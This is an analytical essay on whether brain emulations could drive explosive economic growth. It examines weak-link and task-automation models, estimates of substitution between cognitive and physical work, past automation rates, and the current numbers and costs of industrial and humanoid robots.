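Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much of past growth came from machines taking over more tasks. They estimate that machines did about a third of tasks in American private business in 1950, and that the economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 if machines had improved just as fast but taken over no new tasks. Cost disease accounts for the loss, because machines that get better at a fixed set of tasks take a shrinking share of spending.

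The 87% is a rough number. The two economists had an AI system, ChatGPT's Deep Research, list the essential tasks of each industry and judge which ones machines performed in each decade. If the true rate of automation were half what the system reported, the measured gap between how fast machines and people improve at their tasks would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The 87% of growth lost also depends on σ. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, and a loss of 134% would mean that productivity had fallen. The direction of the result follows from assuming that σ is below 1.

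If ems could do only a fixed set of tasks, the falling computer prices that drive Hanson's basic model would likewise add less and less to growth.

The same arithmetic applies to research. Aghion and colleagues model the production of new ideas as a set of research tasks, some of which machines can do. If machines take over a fixed share of the tasks and σ is below 1, the number of human researchers eventually limits how fast new ideas are produced. Automation then makes the economy richer but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged, at least in the usual case where ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. If σ is 1, the same automation raises the growth rate permanently. Ems could remove the shortage of researchers, but research would still be limited by tasks they can't speed up, such as waiting for cells to grow.

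### Three long-run cases

The long-run outcome depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Aghion and colleagues, and Jones and Tonetti, each work out the consequences if some tasks stay human forever, if machines take over every task by some date, and if the share of tasks done by humans keeps shrinking without reaching zero.

If some tasks stay human forever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5% a year, reasoning that today's graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate of 1950. Nearly all income would end up going to the people who do the human-only tasks, even though machines do almost everything. Applied to ems, this would reverse Hanson's picture, in which human wages collapse and people live off capital.

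If machines take over every task by some date, output no longer depends on human labour and becomes proportional to capital, which an economy can always increase by investing. In Aghion and colleagues' model, the growth rate then equals the rate of technical progress plus the fraction of income saved times the level of technology, so it keeps rising as technology improves. If machines also do all the research, income in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. Hanson assumes that an em in an android body can do any physical job, so his forecast belongs to the case where machines do every task, though the diminishing returns in his equation keep growth steady.

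Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies to Jones mainly by arguing that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general work about as well as a typical person around 2030, and limits such as energy after that. If that is right, human-only tasks would not cap growth. But σ would still matter, because an economy of machines also has inputs it can't easily expand. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient and the laws of thermodynamics limit further gains.

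An em economy could avoid that limit by building more power stations of the same kind. An input that never improves is a weak link only if the economy can't quickly make more of it, as with land. Hanson's equation gives monthly doubling only if land, ores and other fixed inputs are no more than about 2% of production. If σ were 0.5 instead of 1, that 2% would cap output at 50 times its present level, and an economy that doubled every month would reach the cap in under six months.

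In the remaining case, machines take over more and more tasks but never all of them. In Aghion and colleagues' example, they take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. People move into the tasks that are left, so the labour in each one keeps rising, and output grows steadily. The machines' share of income settles at about a third even as their share of tasks approaches 100%, because the few remaining human tasks are expensive.

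With a constant population, the growth rate in this example is the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year divided by 1 − σ, provided that investment can supply the machines. Jones and Tonetti's estimates for the United States are 1.7% a year and a σ of 0.3, which gives 2.4%, close to actual growth in output per hour. Working backwards from Hanson's forecasts shows how fast ems would have to conquer the remaining tasks:

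| Output doubles every | Human share of tasks must halve every (σ = 0.5) | Human share of tasks must halve every (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 3 years | 26 months |
| 1 month | 2 months | 6 weeks |

At a σ of 0.5, if output doubled every month for a year, people would be left with one sixty-fourth of the tasks they had at the start. Ems could bring about the early halvings of people's tasks almost at once by taking over cognitive work. The later halvings would have to come from automating physical tasks and whatever buyers prefer to get from people.

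Historical data cannot show which of the three cases applies, because they cover only tasks that machines have already taken over. Jones and Tonetti fit all three cases to the same American data, and in their slower simulation the paths stay indistinguishable for 75 years. They also find that in the case where the human share keeps shrinking, growth can be either ordinary or explosive, depending on how strongly automation speeds up the invention of more automation.

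### Which work counts as a bottleneck

So far, a bottleneck has meant an essential task that stays scarce while others become cheap. Restrepo (2025) defines the term formally in *We Won't be Missed*. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it to grow without limit. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. Restrepo suggests that bottlenecks include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, science, delivery and policing. He suggests that supplementary work includes literature, hospitality, customer support, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics.

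This definition covers far more than weak links. In an economy with a σ of 1 and a fixed number of builders, output has no ceiling, but the value of an extra builder rises without limit as everything else grows, so building is a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense. The same is true at a σ of 2, where cheap design replaces building quite easily. If physical work is a bottleneck in this sense, builders will be well paid, but growth won't necessarily stop. Growth stops only if σ is below 1 and the amount of physical work stays limited.

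Restrepo concludes that machines eventually take over every bottleneck and that output then grows as fast as computing power. He assumes that computers can do any kind of work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computation, and that total computation grows without limit. If machines did only some of the essential tasks, their output would keep growing while the amount of the other tasks stayed fixed. The scarce tasks would become more valuable until automating them was worth almost any amount of computation.

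For ems, the cognitive half of the first premise is nearly true by definition, since the cost of replicating a person's thinking is the cost of running an emulation of that person's brain. The physical half assumes much of what the sceptics dispute. Restrepo supposes that computers can control machines to do physical work when necessary, and treats computation and energy as a single input without separately counting the time and materials needed to build those machines.

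Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, keeps the definition of a bottleneck but drops the assumption about physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as walking and grasping, but do well at things people find hard, such as mathematics. Bara lets the computing power needed to automate some physical tasks be very high or infinite. If it is infinite, human workers' share of income stays constant however much computing power grows, whereas in Restrepo's model it shrinks to zero.

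However, Bara combines cognitive and physical work with a σ of 1, so physical work slows growth but doesn't cap it. If each accounts for half of costs and the amount of physical work is constant, output grows half as fast as cognitive work. In Bara's example, computing power grows 20% a year, so output would grow 10%. If cognitive work doubled every month, as Hanson's forecast implies for ems, output would still double every two months. To argue that growth would stay ordinary, a sceptic therefore needs a σ below 1.

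The example also has machines taking over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. These dates are not very informative, because the calculation starts with 10^22 operations a year, while the estimate of world AI capacity that the paper cites is 10^22 a second. With the larger starting figure, machines could take over physical work in about six years. But the example's workforce is only about half a million people, and a realistic one would make that date later.

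Bara assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work, because robots have to process sight and movement in real time. Bara's figure for physical work, 10^21 operations an hour, is about 3 × 10^17 a second, which is within the range that Restrepo cites for a whole human brain. An em runs the whole brain whether it is drafting a contract or laying bricks, so the two jobs would take about the same amount of computation. Bricklaying would still cost more, because somebody has to build, power and repair the em's body.

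## How easily an economy works around scarce physical work

A shortage of builders need not prevent the growth Hanson forecasts if cognitive work can easily replace physical work (a high elasticity of substitution, σ) or if the economy finds ways to get more physical work done. Economists have measured σ for many pairs of inputs but lack good data on this one, so both sides of the dispute rely on the closest measurements they can find.

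### Estimates for capital and labour

The σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use comes from studies of how firms trade off capital against labour. They cite a review by Gechert and colleagues (2022), which finds an average of 0.3, as well as Young (2025), who finds 0.4 to 0.5 for the United States, and Oberfield and Raval (2021), who find 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits on σ between tasks. When wages rise, firms cut back on tasks that take a lot of labour and shift some tasks from workers to machines. Studies of capital and labour capture both responses, but σ between tasks covers only the cutting back, so it should be lower than the measured figure.

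The ceiling on output depends heavily on σ, and published values vary. If ems took over tasks worth 95% of output, a σ of 0.7 would raise the ceiling from 3.6 times today's output to about 1,100 times. In 2026, Jones has used 0.3 in work with Tonetti and, by implication, about 0.2 in the calculation that Conversable Economist reports. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a value that goes back to an estimate by Humlum (2019) for three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates fall both above and below 1.

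None of these studies compares the inputs that matter for ems. Capital includes both cranes and office computers, and labour includes both roofers and accountants. The upper limit also holds only if every pair of tasks has the same σ, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. Software might replace bookkeeping well but roofing poorly, and an average would hide the difference.

### Computers against everything else

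Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, examined how well information replaces other things. One of his tests used American consumer spending in 89 categories from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, as they would with σ below 1, but this shift slowed growth in total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. However, for six categories related to information technology, such as telecommunications and internet services, taken as a group, prices fell and the share of spending rose in every period.

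On the production side, Nordhaus judges that σ between capital and labour is close to 1, well above the figure that Jones and Tonetti use. Between information capital and all other inputs, σ seems to be above 1, although for equipment it may have dropped below 1 since 2000. That drop would fit the falling share of income that goes to computers. Jerbashian's *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, which uses data on nine European countries from 1996 to 2020, also finds that σ is above 1 between labour and a combination of information technology and intellectual property, but below 1 between labour and traditional capital.

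These results seem to support Hanson's equation, which has a σ of 1. But both studies count bookkeepers and bricklayers together as labour. When a computer replaces a bookkeeper, one kind of cognitive work replaces another, which is little evidence of whether cheap cognitive work can replace bricklaying.

Fast growth can take decades to arrive even when σ is above 1. Nordhaus simulates an economy with a σ of 1.25, a fixed workforce and information capital that improves by 10% a year, and growth takes about 70 years to exceed the range of his chart. If hardware improved by 35% a year, as in Hanson's basic case, fast growth would arrive considerably sooner. Nordhaus also searched American data up to about 2015 for signs of acceleration, such as rising productivity growth. Four of his six tests were negative or ambiguous, and extrapolating the other two put growth of 20% a year a century or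 more away. Such tests can detect a trend that has already started, but not a sudden change still to come, such as the arrival of the first cheap em.

### Remote work in the pandemic

The closest thing to a measurement of how well cognitive work can replace physical work comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* (Matthew Barnett, 2025) uses the pandemic to argue that σ is far above 1. Barnett had the AI model GPT-4o sort the tasks in a large American database of occupations, and it classed 34% of them as work that people could do entirely from home. In 2020 roughly a third of American workers suddenly switched to remote work. Output fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the spring of 2020, and Barnett thinks that people leaving work altogether may explain much of that. If remote work were a poor replacement for in-person work, output should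 have fallen far more. Fitting the constant-elasticity formula to American data since 2008 gives a σ of 12.9, which Barnett advises readers to take with "a huge grain of salt".

As a second line of evidence, Barnett uses σ between workers with and without college degrees, because jobs that need a degree can often be done remotely. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies suggests a value of about 4, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish low estimates. Education is a loose proxy for remote work, since surgeons and dentists have degrees but work with their hands. For a pessimistic case, Barnett uses a σ of 0.5, which economists often use for substitution between food and all other goods.

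Barnett then multiplies the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000 and lets half of the displaced remote workers move to other jobs. Output about doubles if σ is 0.5. If σ is 10, output rises about 30-fold when the remote workforce grows 100-fold, and about 300-fold when it grows 1,000-fold.

The pandemic evidence is weakest on whether extra office work can replace physical work, which is the question that matters most for ems. The tasks that moved online were the ones easiest to do from home, and the people doing them depended on nurses and delivery drivers who kept going to work. Government spending also propped up output. So the pandemic shows that many office tasks never needed an office, but not that extra office work can replace physical work such as deliveries. Barnett considers this reading and replies that it would make little difference, because ems or AI could then take over a larger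 share of all work. That is true of the first jump in output but not of later growth. If half of all work is remote and σ is 0.5, unlimited remote work doubles output, and growth from that source then ends.

A published reply to Barnett raises the more basic objection that σ can be high today and fall as remote work becomes abundant. One of its examples has two kinds of firm. Remote work is three quarters of an accounting firm's costs and one quarter of a bricklaying firm's. In-person work is the rest, and neither firm can replace one kind of work with the other. But customers switch very easily from bricklaying to accounting. At the start, σ for the whole economy is about 10, because cheaper remote work makes accounting cheaper and customers move to it. Once they have all moved, no more switching is possible. Accounting still needs in-person work, so output levels off at about 2.3 times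 its starting level, however much remote work the economy has.

Every estimate of σ has this weakness, because economists have seen only modest changes in the mix of inputs, while ems might multiply cognitive work a thousandfold. Estimates can also be too low, since firms may need decades to find replacements, and a shorter study would miss them. The last column of the table applies each estimate to cognitive and physical work, assuming that cognitive work is a third of GDP and that nobody changes jobs.

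| Inputs compared | σ | Most that unlimited cognitive work could multiply output |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour (Gechert and colleagues) | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Capital and labour (Young) | 0.4 to 0.5 | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
| Three broad groups of occupations (Humlum) | 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| Capital and labour (Oberfield and Raval) | 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.5 to 2.6 times |
| Capital and labour (Nordhaus) | about 1 | no limit at exactly 1 |
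| Information capital and other inputs (Nordhaus) | above 1 | no limit |
| College-educated and other workers (Epoch AI) | about 4 | no limit |
| Remote and in-person work (Epoch AI) | 12.9 | no limit |

The low estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work, come from better data, but the high ones come from inputs that more closely resemble these two kinds of work. Once cognitive work is very abundant, σ seems more likely to be below 1 than above it, because some jobs require physical work. The estimates don't settle this, though, and even a low σ would leave open how fast the amount of physical work can grow.

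### Moving office workers into physical jobs

If half of all workers did cognitive work and those workers all moved to building sites, warehouses or hospital wards, physical labour would double, and so would any ceiling that σ sets on output. This could happen only once. Output doubles in 18 months in Hanson's basic model and in one month in *The Age of Em*, so the move would make room for only that much more growth.

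The American figures allow less than a doubling of in-person work. If a third of work is remote, moving all remote workers into in-person jobs would increase in-person work by about half, and moving half of them, as Barnett assumes, would increase it by a quarter. With a σ of 0.5, the ceiling on output would rise from 1.5 times today's level to about 1.9 times if half of them moved and 2.3 times if they all did.

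Some workers could shift toward physical work within their existing jobs. In Epoch AI's data, the five most important tasks can all be done remotely in only 13% of occupations, so most jobs mix remote and physical work. A nurse who no longer has to keep records can spend that time with patients without retraining.

Changing occupations is harder. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, AI displaces cognitive workers, who often struggle to find other jobs because, for example, a software engineer can't easily become an electrician. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is then unemployed, and wages in other occupations are 34% higher than they would have been without AI. The scenario probably understates the difficulty of switching, because anyone who finds a job in the other group immediately earns the full wage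 there, despite being inexperienced.

Ems could take over cognitive work more completely than AI does in that scenario, so more people would need to move into physical work, and training an electrician would still take years. An economy that doubled every month would have to double at least twelve times before the first new electricians qualified.

### Products that need less physical work

Firms can also change their products so that each one takes less physical work. In the pandemic, doctors began seeing patients by video, which removed some of the work of running a clinic, though Epoch AI notes that care may have got worse in ways that output statistics miss. Tilling, an example from Jones and Tonetti, changed more slowly, from hand labour to an ox and plough and then to a tractor guided by GPS. No amount of harvesting makes up for an untilled field, so σ between tilling and harvesting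 may be as low as ever, but tilling a field now takes far fewer hours of labour.

Redesign can greatly reduce the energy a task needs, as it has in computing. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, drew about 150 kilowatts. By Nordhaus's figures, a desktop computer of the 2010s drew about 75 watts and needed several trillion times less energy for the same calculation. Computing could therefore grow enormously without better power stations.

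Buyers can ease a shortage of physical work by spending more on things that need little of it, such as entertainment or advice from ems. The historical evidence on whether they would is mixed. Barnett compares textiles and farming, which both mechanised. British textile makers cut their costs so much, and sold so much more cloth, that textiles became a larger part of the economy. American farming also became far more productive, but it now makes up only 1 or 2% of GDP, because people who have enough to eat don't buy much more food when it gets cheaper. Em-made advice could follow either pattern, and people would still need houses, which take physical work to build.

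Halving the physical hours in a product raises the ceiling on output as much as doubling the number of physical workers. Firms can do it more than once, but the pace is a problem. With a fixed physical workforce and no contribution from σ, output could double every 18 months only if the hours in an average product also halved every 18 months, which would leave 1% of today's hours after ten years. In Jones and Tonetti's growth accounts, total factor productivity in American computer manufacturing grew by 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017, which doubles it in about five and a half years. It grew by 3.3% a year in farming, which takes 21 years to double it, and by 1.7% in car-making, which takes 41. Much of the gain in computers came from fitting more transistors onto a chip, and work on drains and roofs has no similar source of gains.

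### Research aimed at the scarce task

High pay for physical work would encourage firms to use existing machines that are too expensive today. Suppose an economy uses only cognitive and physical labour, with cognitive labour making up a third of costs and a σ of 0.5 between them. If cognitive work became unlimited, physical workers' pay would rise to 2.25 times its old level. A bricklaying machine that used to cost twice as much per wall as a bricklayer would then be cheaper, if its own price hadn't risen. With wages growing at 2% a year, a rise of that size takes about 40 years.

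High pay would also encourage people to invent better machines. Most models of weak links leave this out. In the simulations of Jones and Tonetti, growth in a single stock of ideas improves machines by the same percentage at every task, so the tasks machines do worst are still the last to be automated. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that "intense economic incentives" would direct invention at the bottleneck tasks. Coey also points out that people and machines may do a bottleneck task together, in which case better machines make the scarce worker more productive before they can replace anyone.

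Coey also suggests adding digital workers, such as ems, to the model as a kind of labour that grows through its own investment. Extra digital workers relieve a shortage only in the tasks they can do. A million em accountants would not help a building site, but a million em engineers might if they worked on construction machinery. Coey does not estimate the effect of these proposed improvements to the model, so they give a reason to think the simulated growth rates are too low but do not show by how much.

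Incentives also have a mixed record of producing inventions. The relative cost of schools and hospitals has kept rising since Baumol described the trend in 1967, which has given inventors a growing reason to make teaching and nursing more productive. They have made much less progress there than in farming. A large reward doesn't guarantee an invention, although a huge number of em engineers would make one more likely.

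### How quickly machines took over tasks after 1950

Jones and Tonetti's history of automation is the best guide to how fast machines take over tasks from people. They estimate that people did 67% of tasks in American private business in 1950, 45% in 1975, 28% in 2000 and 19% in 2023. The human share halved about every 40 years overall, and about every 17 years in computer manufacturing, the fastest industry they study. In the weak-link model, output can double every 18 months only if the human share halves every two to three years.

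If machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking over any new tasks, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth at a σ of 0.3, and 57% to 134% at a σ between 0.1 and 0.5. Under the same assumption, farming would have lost only 28%. For other industries, the calculation assumes that machines took over no new tasks after 1987, and the losses range from 20% in computer manufacturing to 57% in car-making.

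In the model, automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches to a machine when it costs the same as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine improves and the worker doesn't. The same would be true of ems. An em lawyer who cost as much as a human one would add little to output at first and much more as hardware got cheaper.

This history's weak point is its automation rates, which are ChatGPT's judgements. In the instructions they printed for car-making, Jones and Tonetti tell it to consider the fraction of farms that have automated the task, presumably a leftover from the agriculture version. They plan to repeat the queries many times to obtain margins of error.

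In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti put the loss from the freeze at essentially all productivity growth and called the ChatGPT estimates the "weak link" in their results. The March version puts the loss at 87%. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation. They give no figure for the freeze if the true automation rate was half what ChatGPT reported, but their formula would then guarantee a loss of less than 4%.

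The freeze also assumes that engineers would have kept improving the same machines at the same pace. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would presumably have shifted. If firms could not have automated new tasks, some research would probably have gone into making workers more productive, and the economy would have lost less growth.

Despite these doubts, the history is evidence against assuming that people will always have to do today's physical tasks. If the estimates are roughly right, machines took over about 70% of the tasks that people still did in 1950. But that took 73 years, even though rising wages gave firms good reason to automate quickly. Jones concludes that growth can speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

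Bayesian Investor objects that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of AI systems that can learn many kinds of task. The objection is stronger for ems, because past automation depended on a limited number of human engineers, while an em economy could have as many em engineers as it could run. It would be a mistake to expect such an economy to need another 40 years to halve the human share of tasks. But engineers also had to build prototypes, test them on real sites and wait for factories to mass-produce them, and the record since 1950 doesn't show how much of the delay came from these steps rather than from a shortage of engineers.

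## Manual work before capable robots

Since 1950, automation has mostly meant building a different machine for each task. Ems would need only one kind of machine, a robot body good enough to work in, to do any trade that people practise. How much such a body would speed up growth depends on how much work requires one and how close today's robots are to being good enough.

### How much work needs a body

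The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey covered about 152 million jobs in May 2023. Construction and mining trades made up roughly 4% of them, installation and repair another 4%, factory production 6%, and driving and moving goods 9%. Together, these four groups held about 23% of jobs and earned about 18% of wages. Adding cooks, cleaners, gardeners and farm workers brings the total to about 35% of jobs and 24% of wages.

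Other measures are higher. Barnett sorted tasks and found that people have to do about two thirds of them in person, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of wages pay for work nobody could do remotely. Much of the difference comes from people such as nurses, shop assistants and primary school teachers, who do some of their work with their hands and some by being in the room. The narrow count matters more for the supply of houses, machines and power stations, which an economy has to multiply to keep doubling.

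Manual jobs are hard to automate for different reasons. On a car assembly line, the same part arrives at the same place every minute, so robots have long done the welding and painting. People still fit much of the wiring and trim, because these parts are soft and lie differently each time. A building site changes from day to day. A repairer meets a different fault each time, often in a cramped space, and finds some faults by touch.

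### What a copied brain already knows

Machines do mathematics more easily than they walk or grasp, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grabbing for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that people use them without noticing. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are not very good at it. This history also explains why manual skill is hard to program, since people cannot write down how they do things like tie a shoelace.

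*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from the research non-profit Forethought, gives the shortage of data on physical tasks as one reason to expect AI to take over cognitive work first. Offices already produce documents and meeting notes that developers can use to train AI, while recording manual work is expensive.

An em would not need the data, because a brain scan also copies the parts that control movement, including the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons. But the scan would leave out the spinal cord, which handles reflexes and part of the timing of walking, and the skin of the hand, which supplies touch. Engineers would have to imitate both, or build a body that an em could learn to use without them. The economy would spend little on this learning, because one em could master a new body and the em's owners could then copy the em.

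The missing part is therefore a cheap, dexterous and durable body. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that existing machines are already dexterous enough for an em, because people can do skilled manual work by steering them from a distance. Binder notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

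Binder also notes that remote control was worth paying for only when a person could not be present. One possible reason is that hiring an operator and buying a machine costs more than hiring someone to do the job by hand, which would stop mattering once the operator was a cheap em. Another is that the machine may be slower or clumsier than a hand, which a better or cheaper operator would not fix. The history of remote handling doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

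Robots that learn by imitation give a cleaner test, because a person first does the job with the robot's own limbs or something like them. Toyota's ELEY robot moves on wheels and has two-fingered arms. Ekonomim's *Dünya devinin fabrikalarında 400 bin robot insanlarla birlikte çalışacak* describes how workers teach it by wearing attachments that copy its fingers and repeating a task. After 1,500 repetitions over two weeks, it could fold a T-shirt almost flawlessly. The workers could fold shirts with two fingers from the start, so the two weeks went on training the robot's control system. An em in the same body would probably have needed only a little practice.

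Finding a dropped screw behind a boiler takes much more feeling in the fingers than folding a shirt, though, and robot hands with touch sensing over their whole surface are only now coming to market. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) reports that a spin-off of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot has produced over 15,000 dexterous hands, the newest of which it calls the first with such sensing. None of these examples shows how long a robot hand lasts on a building site, which matters because a worn gearbox has to be replaced, whereas a plumber's skin heals. Binder's view that hardware is not the bottleneck looks right for lifting, welding, sorting and folding, but unproven for repair work and for anything that depends on touch.

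### Robots at the end of 2026

Factories used 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The stock has more than doubled in seven years, but at 9% a year the next doubling would take eight years. The federation expects installations to grow by only about 7% a year between 2026 and 2029.

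Industrial robots are mostly mechanical arms that repeat a programmed movement. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations at $16.7 billion. Its *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) counts 542,000 robots installed in 2024, so the average price is roughly $31,000. Firms also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, and the federation (2026) lists 117,000 of those under transport and logistics.

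Humanoid robots are closer to a body an em could use, and their numbers are growing much faster, from a tiny base. Makers shipped over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to the market researcher Counterpoint, cited in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). For all of 2025, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives about 16,000, while another firm's estimate in Fortune (2026) is just over 13,000. No exact count exists, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) collects estimates for the first half of 2026 of 19,100, 22,000 and over 30,000, the last of which covers Chinese makers alone.

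| Kind of robot | Latest number | Growth | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million in use, 2025 | 9% a year | about $31,000 |
| Professional service robots | almost 250,000 sold, 2025 | 24% a year | not given |
| Humanoid robots | 38,000 shipped, January to September 2026 | first-half shipments up about 300% to 430% on 2025 | $29,600 |

The average humanoid cost $37,000 in 2025 and $29,600 in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026). At that pace the price would halve in about three years, compared with the two years Hanson assumes for computers. Some of the fall may only mean that buyers chose smaller models. The Chinese maker Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500.

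Few of these machines are used for manual work. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. That is about 4,000 robots in factories and warehouses, and Vedomosti describes most industrial use as still experimental. Even if all 38,000 worked round the clock and did the job as well as people, they would replace about 150,000 workers, under half a percent of the Americans in the four manual groups.

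Toyota expects to need about 400,000 robots from 2028. Most would be conventional industrial machines, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026), although several newspapers reported this as an order for humanoids.

Few results have been published on particular tasks. Robots can fold laundry, and in warehouse work they can assemble cardboard boxes and move parts from one bin to another. In China, a joint project of the robot maker Galbot and the delivery company Meituan has moved pharmacy robots from trial to daily use. Makers are still running pilots for assembly work, where a robot has to fit parts together at the speed of the line. AI systems control all of these robots, so the results set a minimum for what a human mind could do with the same hardware. They show less about how long a robot body lasts or what it costs to keep running.

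### Cheap minds directing human hands

The quickest way to raise physical output may be to direct human workers better, because people already have cheap, dexterous and durable bodies. This is the first stage in Forethought's account of an "industrial explosion", in which machines come to build more machines at an increasing rate. The account is about AI, but this stage needs only cognitive ability from the AI, so ems could start it as soon as they were cheap.

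Workers would wear a phone or similar device with a camera and microphone. An AI system, or an em, would watch each of them and give advice in real time, while others used the recordings to improve the way the whole factory or site runs. Forethought estimates the gain by multiplying three numbers:

- Individual workers could become about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
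- Better organisation could add a factor of 3, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average one.
- Office workers moving to manual jobs could add a factor of 2.

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. A forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* expects this increase within a few years.

The factor for better organisation is the weakest. A firm can be more productive than its neighbours because of its location, prices or equipment, and advice through an earpiece changes none of those. Binder's later work on the subject uses American data in which a plant near the top of its industry produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. It assumes that better management, research and software could close only a third of that gap, which leaves a factor of about 1.2. If office workers also add only 50% to the in-person workforce, as the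 American figures suggest, the total gain is about 3.5-fold. That is still nearly two doublings of physical output, but it happens only once and assumes that the supply of cranes, bricks and diesel keeps up.

Moravec's paradox also limits the gain per worker. An em electrician watching through a camera could tell a novice which wire to connect and when to stop, so some displaced office workers could do useful electrical work long before they qualified. But the novice would still need months of practice to learn the manual skills that an electrician can't put into words, and those skills probably explain part of the best workers' lead over the average.

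### Machines that make more machines

After that, Forethought expects robots to replace the human workers until factories can run and build more factories without them. The last doubling of the world's stock of robots took about six years. Forethought estimates, using two rough methods, that the stock would double about once a year in the next stage, given today's physical technology and abundant AI to control the machines.

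One estimate, from Forethought, compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that added value were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought shortens this to a year or less, mainly because very capable AI might run the machines two to four times as productively. Ems would be no cleverer than the best human managers, so less of that adjustment applies to them.

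The other method calculates how long a robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched a highly productive worker could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would earn that back in five months. But the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, and doubling the number of robots means doubling the factories too. Including the cost of the extra factories raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap cognitive labour lowers it to about one year.

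The appendix ends with a less certain estimate than the note's headline figure, putting the first doublings in the real world at "a few years, rather than months or decades".

Forethought also expects robot production to grow faster as manufacturers gain experience. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after production doubles about three times, and if robots cost half as much, the same factories can make twice as many. If the number of robots starts out doubling once a year, reaching a one-month doubling time would take about four years and a 1,700-fold increase in robots. If costs halve only after five doublings, it would take six and a half years and a 250,000-fold increase. These calculations hold only if every other kind of capital gets cheaper at the same rate, and Forethought warns that one kind that lags could hold back the rest.

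### How fast industry could copy itself

A firmer estimate comes from input-output tables, the records governments keep of what each industry buys from the others. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a series of posts, estimates how fast American industries could grow if machines did all the work, methods stayed the same and all output went back into production. It uses the 2017 tables, which cover 398 industries, and official data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns, how fast they wear out, and how many hours plants run.

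Suppose there were a single industry. Each dollar of its yearly output uses up 60 cents' worth of materials and equipment wear, and requires 80 cents' worth of machines and buildings. The remaining 40 cents can buy new machines and buildings, so capacity grows by 0.40 ÷ 0.80, or 50% a year, and doubles in about 17 months.

With many industries the sum has the same form:

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists each industry's output. A·x is the materials the industries use up, D·x is the replacement of worn-out capital, and B·x is the capital they need, so g·B·x is the new capital required to grow at rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the largest g such an economy can sustain and the mix of industries that achieves it. The American economy is far from that mix. To reach it, construction would have to rise from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and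 primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%.

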